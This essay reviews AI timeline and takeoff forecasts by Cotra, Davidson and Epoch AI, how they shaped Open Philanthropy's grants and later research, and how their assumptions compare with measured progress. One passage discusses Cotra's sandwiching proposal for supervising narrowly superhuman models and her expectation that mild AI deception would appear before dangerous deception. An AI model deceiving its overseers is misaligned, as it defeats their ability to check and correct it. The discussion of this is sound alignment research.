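In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) try to estimate how fast and how large such an explosion would be. They start when AI can fully automate AI research, rather than when it can automate all cognitive work. Besides r, the returns to software research, they vary the initial speed-up from automated researchers, the distance to the limits of software efficiency, and how much is lost when many researchers work at the same time. To convert software gains into years of AI progress at the recent rate, they assume that about half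 of recent progress came from better software.

Davidson and Houlden put the chance of more than ten years of progress in under a year at about 20%. This would be a larger and faster change than Davidson's central takeoff, but it still involves no jump. They call their model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and have little faith in its specific numbers.

Later forecasters have kept much of the 2023 framework, and some have rerun it with newer data. *AI Futures Model* (2025) presents the Full Takeoff Model and *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI and the economy, as successors to Cotra's report. A central disagreement is now about the supply of computation for experiments. If 100 million AI researchers have to wait for the same chips, writing code faster won't help them much. They could still make progress by choosing better experiments. Whether software alone could produce a fast takeoff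 depends largely on how far that skill can replace computation.

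## What the reports changed in Open Philanthropy's grantmaking

Open Philanthropy hoped this research would help it decide how to spend its money, but it had made AI a major priority in 2016, four years before the first report. The reports gave it better published arguments for that priority. There is much less evidence that they redirected grants, and very little that any grant depended on takeoff being continuous.

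### The priority came before the reports

Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gives the clearest account of how a forecast affected the budget. He put the chance of TAI within 20 years at 10% or more. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would agree, and highly confident that it would give at least 1%. AI would probably have been one of Open Philanthropy's causes even without his forecast, but the forecast was important to his plan to rank it so highly. In a companion post, Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he described his opinions as fairly representative of the other staff working on the cause.

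Karnofsky arrived at the 10% without a model, relying mainly on long conversations with three young AI researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. All three were close friends of his, and he warned that they weren't a representative sample. He gave less weight to surveys of experts because he thought most respondents answered without much thought. Muehlhauser had reviewed attempts to predict when affordable computers would match the brain's processing power, and found them of very limited use for forecasting AI's abilities. Four years later, Cotra based her forecast on a comparison of this kind that also included the computation needed for training.

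Karnofsky didn't take a position on takeoff in 2016. His definition of transformative AI covered both AI that transformed the economy quickly and AI that set off an unexpected acceleration in some other technology.

By November 2021 Karnofsky could also draw on the reports, but he still put the chance of TAI by 2036 at 10% or more, as he had in 2016. He put the chance by 2100 at two in three, which is between Cotra's 80% and Davidson's 20% but much closer to Cotra's. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* found that he had read both reports correctly, to one significant figure.

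Karnofsky used the reports as evidence in his "Most Important Century" essays, which argue that AI could make this century the most important in history. He has since said that his 2021 probabilities broadly match what he had believed for several years before. This is the best evidence that the reports didn't change his mind about AI timelines.

The reports could still have changed Open Philanthropy's grantmaking. If Cotra had put the chance of TAI by 2036 at 1% instead of 18%, Karnofsky would have had a reason to spend less on AI. She didn't, so the later grants look much as they would have without the reports. The change visible to outsiders is in how Karnofsky justified the spending. In 2016 he wrote that he couldn't realistically expect to convince readers, because so much of his view came from undocumented conversations. By 2021 he could refer them to a model and its spreadsheet.

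### A footnote and $14 million

The most direct link between the reports and a grant programme is a footnote in one version of Open Philanthropy's October 2021 request for proposals. The request was for research on *alignment*, the problem of building AI systems that are more capable than their designers but still reliably try to do what the designers intended. Anyone could apply for up to $1 million over two years. In that version, Open Philanthropy called it plausible that later this century AI will do the vast majority of productive work more cheaply than people. The footnote to this claim cites Cotra's report, both of Davidson's 2021 reports and Karnofsky's essays.

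The request covered only projects that worked with deep learning systems. *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP* (abergal 2021) lists its four research directions:

- measuring and forecasting risks
- improving the use of human feedback in training
- interpretability, or working out what happens inside a trained network
- making AI truthful and honest

Cotra, one of the people who wrote the reports, co-wrote the section on human feedback and so helped to shape what the money would fund. The following April, Open Philanthropy recommended $14,459,002 under almost the same title (*Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*, 2022).

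This is real evidence of influence, but the sentence with the footnote depends very little on the reports' specific findings. Many readers would call AI of that kind plausible this century even on Davidson's 20% estimate for AGI by 2100. The sentence could have been the same if Cotra's median had been 2035 or 2080, and it leaves open whether the change would be sudden.

Other documents say Open Philanthropy intended to use the research but don't name a grant. Karnofsky had called worldview investigations "key inputs into our cause prioritization". In *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021*, Coefficient Giving wrote more tentatively that Roodman's report might help inform future funding priorities.

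Open Philanthropy's grant records can also omit funding. Someone searched them for a set of AI forecasts that Steinhardt had commissioned, found nothing, and concluded that Open Philanthropy probably hadn't paid for the forecasts. Steinhardt replied that it had, and guessed that the money had gone directly to the forecasting company, Hypermind. The fact that most grant records don't cite the reports is therefore weak evidence that grantmakers ignored them.

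The staff's beliefs don't fully explain where the money went, because much of it belongs to Good Ventures. A commenter on *lukeprog's quick takes* argues that outsiders need to know what Good Ventures is likely to fund on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, which may differ from what the staff consider most cost-effective.

### The value of the last dollar

Cotra also worked on a more direct way to turn forecasts into budgets. In a February 2021 Q&A with readers, she said she was trying to estimate how much the "last long-termist dollar" could reduce the risk of a catastrophe that ended or permanently damaged civilisation. A funder's last dollar goes to the least valuable grant it expects to make. If the last dollar spent on AI safety would do more good than the last dollar spent on malaria, the funder should move money from malaria to AI safety until both do equal good.

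Kokotajlo asked whether it would matter much if everyone's median date moved from 2050 to 2032. Cotra thought it would make a difference to Open Philanthropy's priorities, which implies that she expected the date to affect spending. She added that colleagues were working on projects that could convince them of much earlier dates than hers, which makes it harder to argue that the organisation had settled on 2050.

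Kokotajlo then asked what she would conclude if TAI arrived in 2025. She said it would mean she had overestimated how much training TAI needed and had been wrong about the plausibility of "ultra-sudden takeoff". It would also mean she had relied too heavily on the fact that AI still earned little and that its economic value seemed to be rising smoothly.

Her answer suggests how an assumption about takeoff could have affected the budget. Expecting gradual progress made her dates later, and later dates can lower the value of spending on AI now. But that expectation and her trust in markets had together delayed her dates by perhaps five to ten years, less than the 18 years in Kokotajlo's question. Nobody has documented a grant that would have changed because of this delay.

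### Yudkowsky's charge and the replies

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (December 2025), Yudkowsky accused Open Philanthropy of letting bad forecasts control its funding. He thought its position in 2020 centred on Cotra's median of 2050, and that most of the leaders who disagreed expected AI even later. He also objected to Carlsmith's 2021 estimate of about a 5% risk from power-seeking AI. He said Open Philanthropy staff told him in person that Cotra's and Carlsmith's reports represented the views that would determine his institute's chances of a grant.

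He asked for evidence that people who expected AI within 30 years, or who put the chance of ruin above 10%, had controlled substantial funding before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Internal debate wouldn't count, because an organisation can tolerate dissent without acting on it.

Several replies showed that people near Open Philanthropy had expected AI much sooner. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, reported a 2017 exercise in which eight staff at the university's Future of Humanity Institute drew their forecasts for AGI. The medians of their forecasts were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The philosopher William MacAskill recalled that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than the date forecast in Cotra's report. These replies are good evidence against Yudkowsky's claim that Oxford shared the 2050 view, but they don't answer his question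 about who controlled the money.

The replies about funding are in the LessWrong comments on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had worked at a centre that Open Philanthropy funded, agreed with part of the post's criticism. He thought that if the organisation had to have a single view around 2020, it would have been a median AI timeline of about 30 years and a 10% chance of ruin. But he doubted that this had much effect on grants for technical research, because people almost always want to act on the possibility of earlier AI and higher risk, where they have more influence.

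Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, made the same argument in more detail. He believed that most AI safety money had targeted scenarios in which AI would arrive sooner and pose more risk than Yudkowsky described. He thought that a policy of doing whatever was best assuming AI was more than 30 years away would have produced very different grants.

The median might matter so little because more than half of a grant's expected value can come from a case the grantmaker considers unlikely. Suppose a grantmaker puts the chance of TAI by 2036 at 10% and thinks a grant would do ten times as much good if TAI came by then as it would otherwise. The early case contributes 0.1 × 10 = 1 to the grant's expected value, and the later case contributes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

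Shlegeris's argument depends mostly on the factor of ten, though, which is open to question. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* points out that some work that yields benefits only over decades can't be postponed without some loss, so a funder who concentrates on early dates may give up more than the argument suggests. The paper also points out that money spent on the early case can build a research community that is still useful if AI comes later.

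Karnofsky said that between 2016 and 2022, when he oversaw the work on AI risk, he spent significant time asking what Open Philanthropy should do if it had ten years, five years or three. He thought a 10% to 50% chance by 2036 was enough to justify urgent action. He compared himself to a trader who needs to know whether to buy a share and how to limit the risk, but doesn't need a full forecast of its price. He now puts the chance by about 2031 above 50%, and has accepted that his earlier dates might count as bad ones.

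He also thought that doing what people who forecast earlier dates wanted would often have been worse. He recalled that many of them favoured spending faster on alignment research and doing less on policy, and that some treated the amount of money going out as a target in itself.

These accounts agree with one another and come from people who knew the organisation well. However, Karnofsky was defending his own decisions, and the only document Shlegeris cited was Karnofsky's 2016 post. That post shows that a 10% chance of early AI raised the cause's priority, but not which projects the money later went to. Yudkowsky wasn't satisfied either. He thought that a funder who pays for papers "just in case", while telling everybody that disaster is unlikely, tends to get papers that do more harm than good.

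### Did grantees tell the funder what it wanted to hear?

Yudkowsky also suspected that researchers adapted their conclusions to suit Open Philanthropy. Shah remembered its staff trying to prevent this. He once asked a staff member for an opinion, and they declined to give it in case grantees adjusted their views to match. Shah found this frustrating, and admitted that some researchers might have conformed anyway.

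As an example of distorted research, Yudkowsky cited experienced forecasters who had given AI only a 1% chance of winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Another commenter checked the 2022 forecasting tournament and found that the forecasters had given it at least a 5% chance. The same forecasters expected the largest training run to cost $35 million in 2024 and $100 million in 2030, while Cotra had predicted $1 billion in 2025. If they had wanted to please Open Philanthropy, their estimates should have been closer to hers.

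Yudkowsky partly accepted this, but thought Open Philanthropy might have welcomed disagreement only from people who expected slower progress. His main evidence was the 2023 AI Worldviews Contest, in which Open Philanthropy offered prizes for essays that challenged its views. Entrants could address the chance of AGI by 2043, or the chance of catastrophe from losing control of AGI if AGI arrived by 2070. According to Yudkowsky, all the prize money went to essays arguing for later dates or lower risk.

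When Open Philanthropy announced the winners, one reader asked whether any entry had changed a judge's mind. Another worried that the funder seemed to be losing its sense of urgency at the worst possible time. An organiser answered that the entries hadn't changed the judges' views very much, and that the best challenges to the organisation's views would naturally be more sceptical than the organisation. This explains why the winners disagreed with the judges, but not why they all disagreed in the same direction, since an essay arguing for earlier dates and higher risk would also have been a challenge.

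Neither contest question was about takeoff, but one of the winning essays was. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope disputed a version of the argument from chimpanzees and humans. He argued that human abilities grew rapidly once culture let each generation keep what earlier ones had learned, and that AI training has no equivalent barrier to overcome, so the human leap is no reason to expect one from AI. The prize shows that the judges valued an argument against sudden progress, but there is no sign that the essay affected a grant.

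### What money for a sudden takeoff would have bought

Nearly all the testimony in this dispute is about dates and the level of risk. Shah, Shlegeris and Karnofsky say that grants allowed for early AI, but none of them says Open Philanthropy set money aside for a possible jump in AI progress. Any influence of the continuity assumptions has to be inferred from what it funded.

Open Philanthropy's later *Request for Proposals* (2025) comes closest to stating a continuity assumption. It predicted that developers would release the most capable AI system in history that year, perhaps several times, without spectacular breakthroughs and through "just the same steady progress we've seen for the last few years". This forecast covers only one year, so people who expect a sudden takeoff could accept it. But it does suggest that Open Philanthropy by then generally expected smooth progress when it made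 grants.

The table compares how useful several kinds of spending would be under the gradual and sudden takeoff views. The comparisons follow from the arguments for each view and do not appear in the grant records.

| Spending | If takeoff is gradual | If takeoff is sudden |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments on existing deep learning systems | The results probably apply to slightly stronger successors | The results help only if the decisive system works in a similar way |
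| Measuring and forecasting risks | Weaker systems give early signs of danger | The signs may come too late or never appear |
| Theory that doesn't depend on particular systems | Researchers can test it as AI improves | It matters more, because there may be no time for tests |
| Policy | Governments can learn from smaller accidents | Governments need rules in place beforehand |
| Money held in reserve | It can pay for research during takeoff | It loses most of its value once takeoff begins |

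The 2021 alignment programme fits the gradual column best. Its decision to fund only work with deep learning makes most sense if powerful AI will resemble the systems of the time, which Cotra's framework also assumes. But the programme could still have had some value in a sudden takeoff. In the scenario Cotra imagined for 2025, a coding model rapidly trains more powerful successors. Those successors would probably still be neural networks, so interpretability research might apply to them. That research would be much less useful if the jump came from a missing ingredient nobody had yet studied.

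A funder who expected a sudden takeoff would probably have given more to theoretical work such as that of Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Open Philanthropy's early support for the institute was modest, but this may have had little to do with its views on takeoff. One commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* recalled a grant report in which Open Philanthropy had considered giving between $500,000 and $1.5 million, and chose the lowest amount because of the signal a larger grant would send. The commenter had also heard a rumour that academics dismissed the institute's staff as cranks and that Open Philanthropy feared for its own credibility.

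It is also unclear what a larger grant would have bought. In a discussion of *What just happened*, a retrospective on alignment research, one participant thought more money in 2016 would have paid for a small team's attempt to build a safe AI that could improve itself. Another doubted this, because Yudkowsky has said he already considered the situation hopeless in 2015.

Whether takeoff is gradual or sudden should most clearly affect how much money Open Philanthropy keeps in reserve. Suppose $10 million does one unit of good if spent today, three if spent during a gradual takeoff, when researchers can study systems close to the dangerous ones, and none if spent during a sudden takeoff. Waiting is then better if the chance of a gradual takeoff is above one third. Davidson put the chance of a substantial jump around human level at 6%, so by his estimate waiting would be worth 0.94 × 3, or about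 2.8 units.

But grants also take time to produce results. If choosing grants, hiring people and getting results takes three years, a continuous takeoff that lasts one year is as bad for the reserve as a jump. Davidson's median takeoff was three years, so there is roughly an even chance of having enough time, and the value of waiting falls to about 1.5 units. Most of the advantage of waiting disappears if the work takes longer than three years, or if a dollar does only twice as much good during takeoff. The length of takeoff therefore matters more than whether it contains a jump when a funder is deciding how much to hold back.

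Even a funder who expected to have no time left might not have been able to spend the reserve well. Shah recalled few projects in 2020 that were ready to persuade the public that AGI would arrive sooner or that the risk was higher. Looking back, Karnofsky didn't wish that Open Philanthropy had tried harder to spend money, even assuming that AGI was now about a year away.

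## What the reports changed in research

The reports' influence is easier to trace in research than in grants because researchers usually cite the work they build on. It is clearest in forecasting, where people reused Cotra's model with their own numbers. There is weaker evidence that the reports influenced Epoch AI's data on AI trends, which Epoch seems to have begun collecting for other reasons. The evidence is also weaker for experiments on existing AI systems, which the success of language models might have prompted anyway.

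### Epoch AI and the counting of computation

Epoch AI began as a spare-time project. According to *The Researcher Trying to Glimpse the Future of AI* (Henshall, 2024), Jaime Sevilla started a doctorate at the University of Aberdeen in 2020 and noticed during the pandemic that nobody was systematically tracking trends in machine learning. He and Pablo Villalobos went through hundreds of papers and recorded how much computation and data each system had used. Volunteers joined them, and in April 2022 the group became an organisation.

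Sevilla gave a similar account in an interview with Filan (2024), *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*. The only precedent he mentioned was a 2018 analysis by OpenAI. The group's first major paper, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, expands that analysis from 15 systems to 123 and doesn't cite Cotra. This is fairly good evidence that her report didn't prompt the data collection.

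Open Philanthropy was already funding Sevilla, though, according to the paper's acknowledgements, and its *Epoch — General Support (2022)* records a grant of $1,960,000 in June 2022. Longterm Wiki, which reproduces the funder's grant descriptions, lists another $6,922,565 for general support, and its *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* lists a further $4,132,488 over two years. These three grants and the small one for worldview investigations total about $13.2 million.

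When Epoch AI launched, it named Open Philanthropy as a close collaborator and said it wanted to improve forecasts of transformative AI, which was Open Philanthropy's own term. Davidson was an adviser, and Hobbhahn, one of the seven founders, later published his own version of Cotra's model. The reports therefore probably influenced what Epoch did with its data. The grants are weaker evidence of this, because a funder trying to forecast transformative AI would have wanted such data whatever Cotra's median had been.

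Policymakers, as well as forecasters, have used the data. The European Union's AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI set stricter rules for models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Lennart Heim, one of Epoch's founders, told Henshall that the database had been invaluable to the people writing such rules.

Companies now publish less about their training runs, so Epoch often has to estimate how much computation they used. For Google's Gemini Ultra, it made one estimate from the chips Google probably had and how long Google probably used them. It made another from the model's test scores, by estimating how much computation earlier models would have needed to score as well. The two roughly agreed, at about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, though Sevilla told Filan that the figure could be off by a factor of five. The second method assumes that scores rise predictably with computation,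 so a test of capability continuity that uses Epoch's data will be partly circular unless it leaves out estimates that depend on test scores.

Epoch's measurements can test Cotra's estimates of spending, prices and algorithms, but not her idea that human inventions lag behind nature by a similar factor in different fields, which she used to compare AI with the brain. In a comment on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Shah called the support for this idea small and fragile. He said he would believe it much more if somebody compared more inventions and repeated the comparison for earlier dates, such as 1950 and 2000.

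### GATE, a model that credits Cotra

The most direct citation is in *GATE*, Epoch's 2025 model of AI and the economy. It credits Moravec and Cotra with inspiring the step that converts computation into a share of tasks AI can do. The model repeats a cycle:

1. Investment in chips and research increases the supply of effective compute.
2. Effective compute determines which tasks AI can do and how many "digital workers" are available for each.
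3. People and digital workers produce output, and part of it pays for more investment.

The number of digital workers on a task is the computation available to run them divided by the computation each one needs. If the largest model was trained with less computation than a task requires, developers can compensate by using more computation to run it, up to a limit. Suppose the computation needed to run it rises in proportion to the shortfall, up to a factor of 100. A task that requires 50 times the largest model's training computation is then possible with 50 times the usual running computation, but a task that requires 200 times as much isn't possible yet.

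This softens Cotra's all-or-nothing threshold, because many tasks become possible at a high price and then get cheaper. But the gradual rise in automation is still an assumption. Inputs also change smoothly, partly because building chips or factories faster costs more. The standard version gives investors perfect foresight, whereas in Davidson's 2023 model they spend more only after seeing impressive AI results. An optional setting makes investors uncertain and lets them learn from results.

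GATE lists among its limitations that it assumes no shortage of training data, uses a fixed set of tasks, and treats all algorithmic progress as a single multiplier. Yudkowsky criticized effective compute for this last simplification, and his criticism still applies.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a more serious criticism in Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*. He thought GATE was better than earlier models at representing how money earned from automation pays for new chip factories. But as far as he could tell, it made "fatal assumptions" that amounted to ignoring superhuman performance. He couldn't see how the model handled AI getting better at research, or whether AI could build chip factories faster than people do. Even GATE's 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than the takeoff he considered most likely.

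Greenblatt spent about three hours on the review and skimmed some sections, so he may have missed details, but GATE's design supports part of his objection. It measures AI labour in human-worker equivalents and holds technology outside AI constant, so AI scientists in the model can't discover a better battery or a cheaper way to build houses. Davidson's 2021 growth models allow much faster growth because their AI workers improve all technology. GATE keeps Cotra's link between computation and ability but leaves out much of what could make a continuous takeoff fast.

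### Cotra's spreadsheet with other numbers

Kokotajlo has said that he reached a median near 2030 by putting his own numbers into Cotra's spreadsheet. The hand calculation used earlier for her medium-horizon anchor shows how this is possible. Prices and spending stay the same in every row, and only the anchor and the rate of algorithmic progress change:

| Anchor | Computation required halves every | Median requirement becomes affordable |
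|---|---|---|
| Medium horizon | 2 years | 2045 |
| Short horizon | 3 years | 2036 |
| Short horizon, with no limit on algorithmic progress | 1 year | 2030 |

These settings are illustrations, not Kokotajlo's own. They show that someone can accept the whole structure of the model and still expect TAI twenty years earlier than Cotra did. They also leave the question of takeoff open, as she did.

Kokotajlo's account is strong evidence that he used the model, but weaker evidence that the model led him to expect AI soon. A person who already expects AI soon can choose inputs that produce an early date. The model could still have helped by showing which inputs an early date requires, so others could debate those inputs instead of the date.

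Other forecasters kept the approach but replaced the biological comparisons. Epoch's "Direct Approach" estimates how much computation a model would need before readers could no longer tell its writing from a person's, even at the length of a scientific paper. Sevilla told Filan that the estimate was best treated as an upper bound, because useful writing is easier to produce than a perfect imitation. According to Henshall, the resulting model gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2033. Sevilla also said that Cotra's evolution anchor influenced his view of the most computation AI could need. He spread his probability roughly evenly from 10²⁶ to 10³⁶ FLOP, a range of 10 orders of magnitude, compared with about 22 in her model.

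Shah, another forecaster, wrote that if forced to give a date, he would rely mostly on the models descended from Cotra's and on METR's measurements of AI's abilities. He thought Cotra's original dates were too late mainly because she left out the help weaker AI would give to research, and he credited Davidson with correcting this. He also recalled that some communities deferred heavily to Open Philanthropy's views, more because of its staff's reputation as good thinkers than its money.

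### Does AI 2027 descend from the report?

In April 2025 Kokotajlo and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates programming and then becomes far more capable than people, all during 2027. People dispute whether it derives from Cotra's report. Kokotajlo used her spreadsheet, and his group later described other compute-based models as successors to hers, which supports the link. But the scenario's speed depends on AI accelerating AI research, which her model omits, so in that respect it is closer to Davidson's 2023 report.

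The dates depend on different evidence too. AI Futures Project explains in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that its forecasts use effective compute together with METR's measurements of programming ability. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions it graded were about computation, but it averaged the results by category so that these wouldn't dominate. It did this because most of its uncertainty is about what a given amount of computation can achieve, and it can now measure abilities directly. The evidence therefore supports a link through effective compute and through Kokotajlo, but not through the biological anchors.

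METR's measure has a similar name to Cotra's horizon length but is a different quantity. Horizon length measures the wait for feedback during training. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then finds the task length an AI can complete with a given reliability, such as 50% or 80%. A model that learned only from quick feedback might still finish a task that takes a person all day. Both measures use time because it is a natural way to compare tasks, so the similar names don't show that METR took the idea from Cotra.

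METR's results can still help test her forecast. In her formula, training computation rises in proportion to horizon length, so going from one-minute to eight-hour horizons multiplies it by 480. If AI makes the same progress in METR's tests while training computation grows much less than that, developers have probably found one of the shortcuts she described, such as rewarding intermediate steps. That would favour her shorter horizons and earlier dates. It wouldn't show that progress is continuous, because a shortcut could arrive gradually or all at once.

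### Cotra's proposal to practise on existing models

In early 2021 Cotra proposed that alignment researchers work with models that were already "narrowly superhuman", meaning they could outperform at least some people at a particular task. GPT-3, for example, had been trained on so much medical text that it could probably give better health advice than strangers on Reddit. But it was trained to continue text, so it tended to imitate those strangers instead. Cotra wanted researchers to find out how people could get a model's best advice when it had learned more about the subject than they had.

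She called one way of studying this *sandwiching*, because the model's ability lies between those of two groups of people. With a model that writes code, it would work as follows:

1. Professional programmers train the model to a high standard.
2. People who can't program try to train it to the same standard. They may use other models to explain technical terms, or divide the problem into parts they can judge.
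3. Researchers compare the results and look for methods that also work in other subjects.

The professionals supply correct answers to compare against, which won't be available once AI is better than everyone. Researchers can therefore test now whether a method of supervision works, and rely on it later when they can no longer check.

That last step depends on capability continuity, because Cotra's two arguments both require intermediate systems to exist. She saw no particular reason why a method should stop working when a model went from slightly worse than the best people to slightly better. She also expected mild forms of deception to appear before dangerous ones, which would let researchers study them safely.

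A simple example shows how much intermediate systems can help. Suppose AI has to improve through five stages, and a method of supervision has a 20% chance of failing at each. If AI jumps over all the stages, the method has a 0.8⁵, or 33%, chance of still working at the end. If researchers can test the method on the systems at every stage and repair three failures out of four, its chance of getting through each stage rises to 95%, and through all five to 77%. But repairs take time, so a continuous takeoff that passes through all five stages in a few weeks might be little better than a jump.

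Yudkowsky was more positive about the proposal than Cotra had expected, but he doubted that success on weaker models would carry over to stronger ones. A method might work only because the AI couldn't yet model human psychology in detail, or because nobody had optimised it very hard. He wanted researchers to list these conditions with their results. Capabilities could rise smoothly and still reach a point where one of them fails, so continuity makes the experiments more useful but doesn't make them reliable.

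Other benefits would remain even if abilities jumped suddenly. Researchers would have better tools for collecting human feedback, more practice in using them, and more helpful AI assistants, all of which would still be valuable if the new system were a neural network that learned from feedback in much the same way. Their value depends on later systems having a similar design, not on abilities improving smoothly. The tools could still work after a sudden jump that came from enlarging an existing network, but even a gradual move to a different kind of AI could make them useless.

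Cotra also suggested that this research could make takeoff less sudden. If developers didn't learn to use their models' abilities on tasks that are hard to evaluate, the models might seem nearly useless until somebody solved the problem, and then quickly become extremely useful. She called this an "unforced sudden takeoff". It would break impact continuity without a jump in the underlying abilities. She thought an extreme version was unlikely, presumably because companies have strong reasons to make their models useful.

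### Would language models have led there anyway?

Cotra's forecasting fits well with her alignment proposal. In her 2021 interview with Filan, she said that a plausible case for TAI within 10 to 20 years would let Open Philanthropy be "a lot more opinionated", because it might already know which institutions and network designs would matter. If TAI were at least 30 years away, she would have put more weight on slower projects, such as working with high-school students, and less on the machine-learning researchers of the time. This reasoning bases her research priorities on early dates and familiar designs and does not rely on smooth progress.

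But the success of language models could have produced the same agenda without her report. Cotra said the idea wasn't original to her and that people at OpenAI and DeepMind had been thinking along similar lines. In 2020 Christiano's team at OpenAI had already used human feedback to train a model whose summaries of Reddit posts were better than the posters' own. Cotra thought the work had only recently become possible, because before about 2019 researchers had hardly any models that could outperform people at such tasks.

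Her estimates suggest that advocacy affected when the work happened more than whether it did. She guessed that a comparable paper on human feedback would have taken about another year without Christiano, and she thought the wider programme might be delayed by a couple of years without a push from people worried about AI risk. Her forecasting report could account for only part of that push.

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020 and Cotra shared her draft that September, so any increase in alignment experiments after 2020 could be due to either. Dated documents would be more useful than the order of events, especially research proposals written before ChatGPT came out in November 2022 that give reasons for working with existing models. For Epoch, Sevilla's first application to Open Philanthropy might show whether he had Cotra's forecast in mind. It would also help to know whether laboratories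 with no connection to Open Philanthropy started similar work at the same time.

Another test is to look for features that commercial pressure wouldn't produce. A company that wants a good coding model has no reason to replace expert programmers with people who can't code, so sandwiching experiments are much better evidence of Cotra's influence than human feedback in general. Researchers at Anthropic published one in 2022 and credited the design to her. But they were following her alignment proposal, which they could have done without accepting her forecast or expecting a continuous takeoff.

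## How the assumptions compare with measured AI progress

Cotra and Davidson assumed that spending, chips and algorithms would follow smooth trends. The trends have been smooth, but the combined trend has been much steeper than Cotra or Davidson forecast, mostly because algorithms improved so quickly. AI abilities have also risen fairly steadily, though faster since 2024, and AI is now speeding up AI research. World output is still growing at about 3% a year, so AI has had little visible effect on it.

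### Smooth inputs at the wrong slope

In 2025, John Crox reran Davidson's takeoff model with newer data from Epoch AI. Alexander used Crox's work in his February 2026 review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, to explain why Cotra's dates were too late. The table shows each input's yearly growth factor. Cotra's factors follow from her doubling and halving times. Davidson's factor for spending comes from three settings in his model: 3% growth in the economy, 19% growth in the share of the economy spent on chips, and 55% growth in the share of those chips used to train AI.

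| Yearly growth factor | Cotra (2020) | Davidson (2023) | Epoch's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | 4 until 2025, then 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.5 to 2.6 |
| Computation per dollar | 1.3 | Slow growth | 1.35 to 1.6 |
| Length of training runs | Left out | Left out | Part of the total |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.2 to 1.4 | 1.3 | 3 |
| Effective compute | About 7 until 2025, then 2.1 to 2.5 | 2.5 | 10.7 to 12 |

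Cotra's forecast for the early 2020s was more accurate than her median date suggests. She predicted a $1 billion training run in 2025, which was too high by a factor of two or three, since Epoch estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 cost about $400 million to train. But she expected spending growth to slow sharply after 2025 and algorithms to contribute little throughout.

Crox and Alexander give different figures for the old forecast. Crox says effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year in Davidson's model (1.9 times 1.3). Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected AI to get 3.6 times better every year, but he probably reused the wrong number, because earlier in the same essay he gives 3.6 as Epoch's figure for the growth of physical computation. A forecast of 3.6 wouldn't be absurd, since multiplying 2.5 by Cotra's 1.3 for cheaper chips gives about 3.3. Both figures are far below the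 measured rate, at which effective compute rises tenfold in about one year. The same rise would take two and a half years at Crox's figure and 1.8 years at Alexander's.

The measurements aren't fully consistent with each other either. Crox cites growth of 4 to 5 times a year in physical computation, but spending and chip prices together explain growth of only about 3.5 times a year if chips improve by 35% a year. Longer training runs could account for some of the difference.

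Alexander attributes most of the error to algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year instead of the assumed 30%, a 243-fold gain over five years instead of less than fourfold. Besides the image-recognition study, Cotra had evidence that the running time of software for a standard kind of optimisation problem had halved every 13 months. She also had an older study of six fields, which Christiano read as showing halving times of 13 to 36 months. She chose slower rates than most of this evidence suggested because she thought researchers improve faster on a fixed test than on a goal nobody has reached.

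The opposite turned out to be true. Researchers have already found most of the savings on an old, easy test, while the hardest tasks still have plenty of room for improvement. Later research found that the rate of improvement can differ by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks.

Alexander thinks correcting this one number would have brought Cotra's forecast very close. For the medium-horizon anchor, at least, that is true only without her limit on algorithmic progress. At threefold a year, algorithmic progress would reach her thousandfold limit in just over six years, and the crossing date in the earlier hand calculation would stay at 2045. Without the limit, the date would move to 2032.

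Crox made two changes to Davidson's model, with these effects on the date of full automation:

| Version of the model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Original interactive version | About 2040 |
| With Epoch's growth rates | Late 2034 |
| With a lower computation requirement | 2032 |
| With both | Late 2028 |

The lower requirement is based on Crox's guess that the best systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. He estimated their effective compute at about 10²⁷ FLOP and kept Davidson's assumption that going from 1% to 100% of tasks takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute. On these assumptions, full automation needs about 2 × 10³² FLOP instead of 10³⁶.

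Crox also worked out three scenarios in which growth could slow as training runs became too expensive. Full automation arrives in 2027 or 2028 in the first, 2026 in the second, and 2035 in the third, for an average of about 2030. Alexander credits the 2030 date to Epoch's numbers, but those numbers alone bring it forward only to late 2034. The rest of the shift depends on how much research AI could already do in 2024, which Crox found hard to estimate from evidence.

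The assumption that inputs to AI progress would grow smoothly has held up much better than the forecast dates. The forecasters got the rate of growth wrong, but they would have been just as wrong if they had expected jumps. However, a single yearly rate for algorithmic progress can't show whether the gains came evenly or from a few large advances.

### Task lengths and the bend of 2024

The longest record of AI abilities on a single scale is METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A system's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR (2026) found that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. After METR added longer tasks in January 2026, the doubling time since 2023 was 131 days, compared with 165 days on the old set. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives 129 days after a later correction, with a 95% range of 104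 to 158. At that rate the horizon grows about sevenfold a year, compared with a little over threefold when it doubles every seven months.

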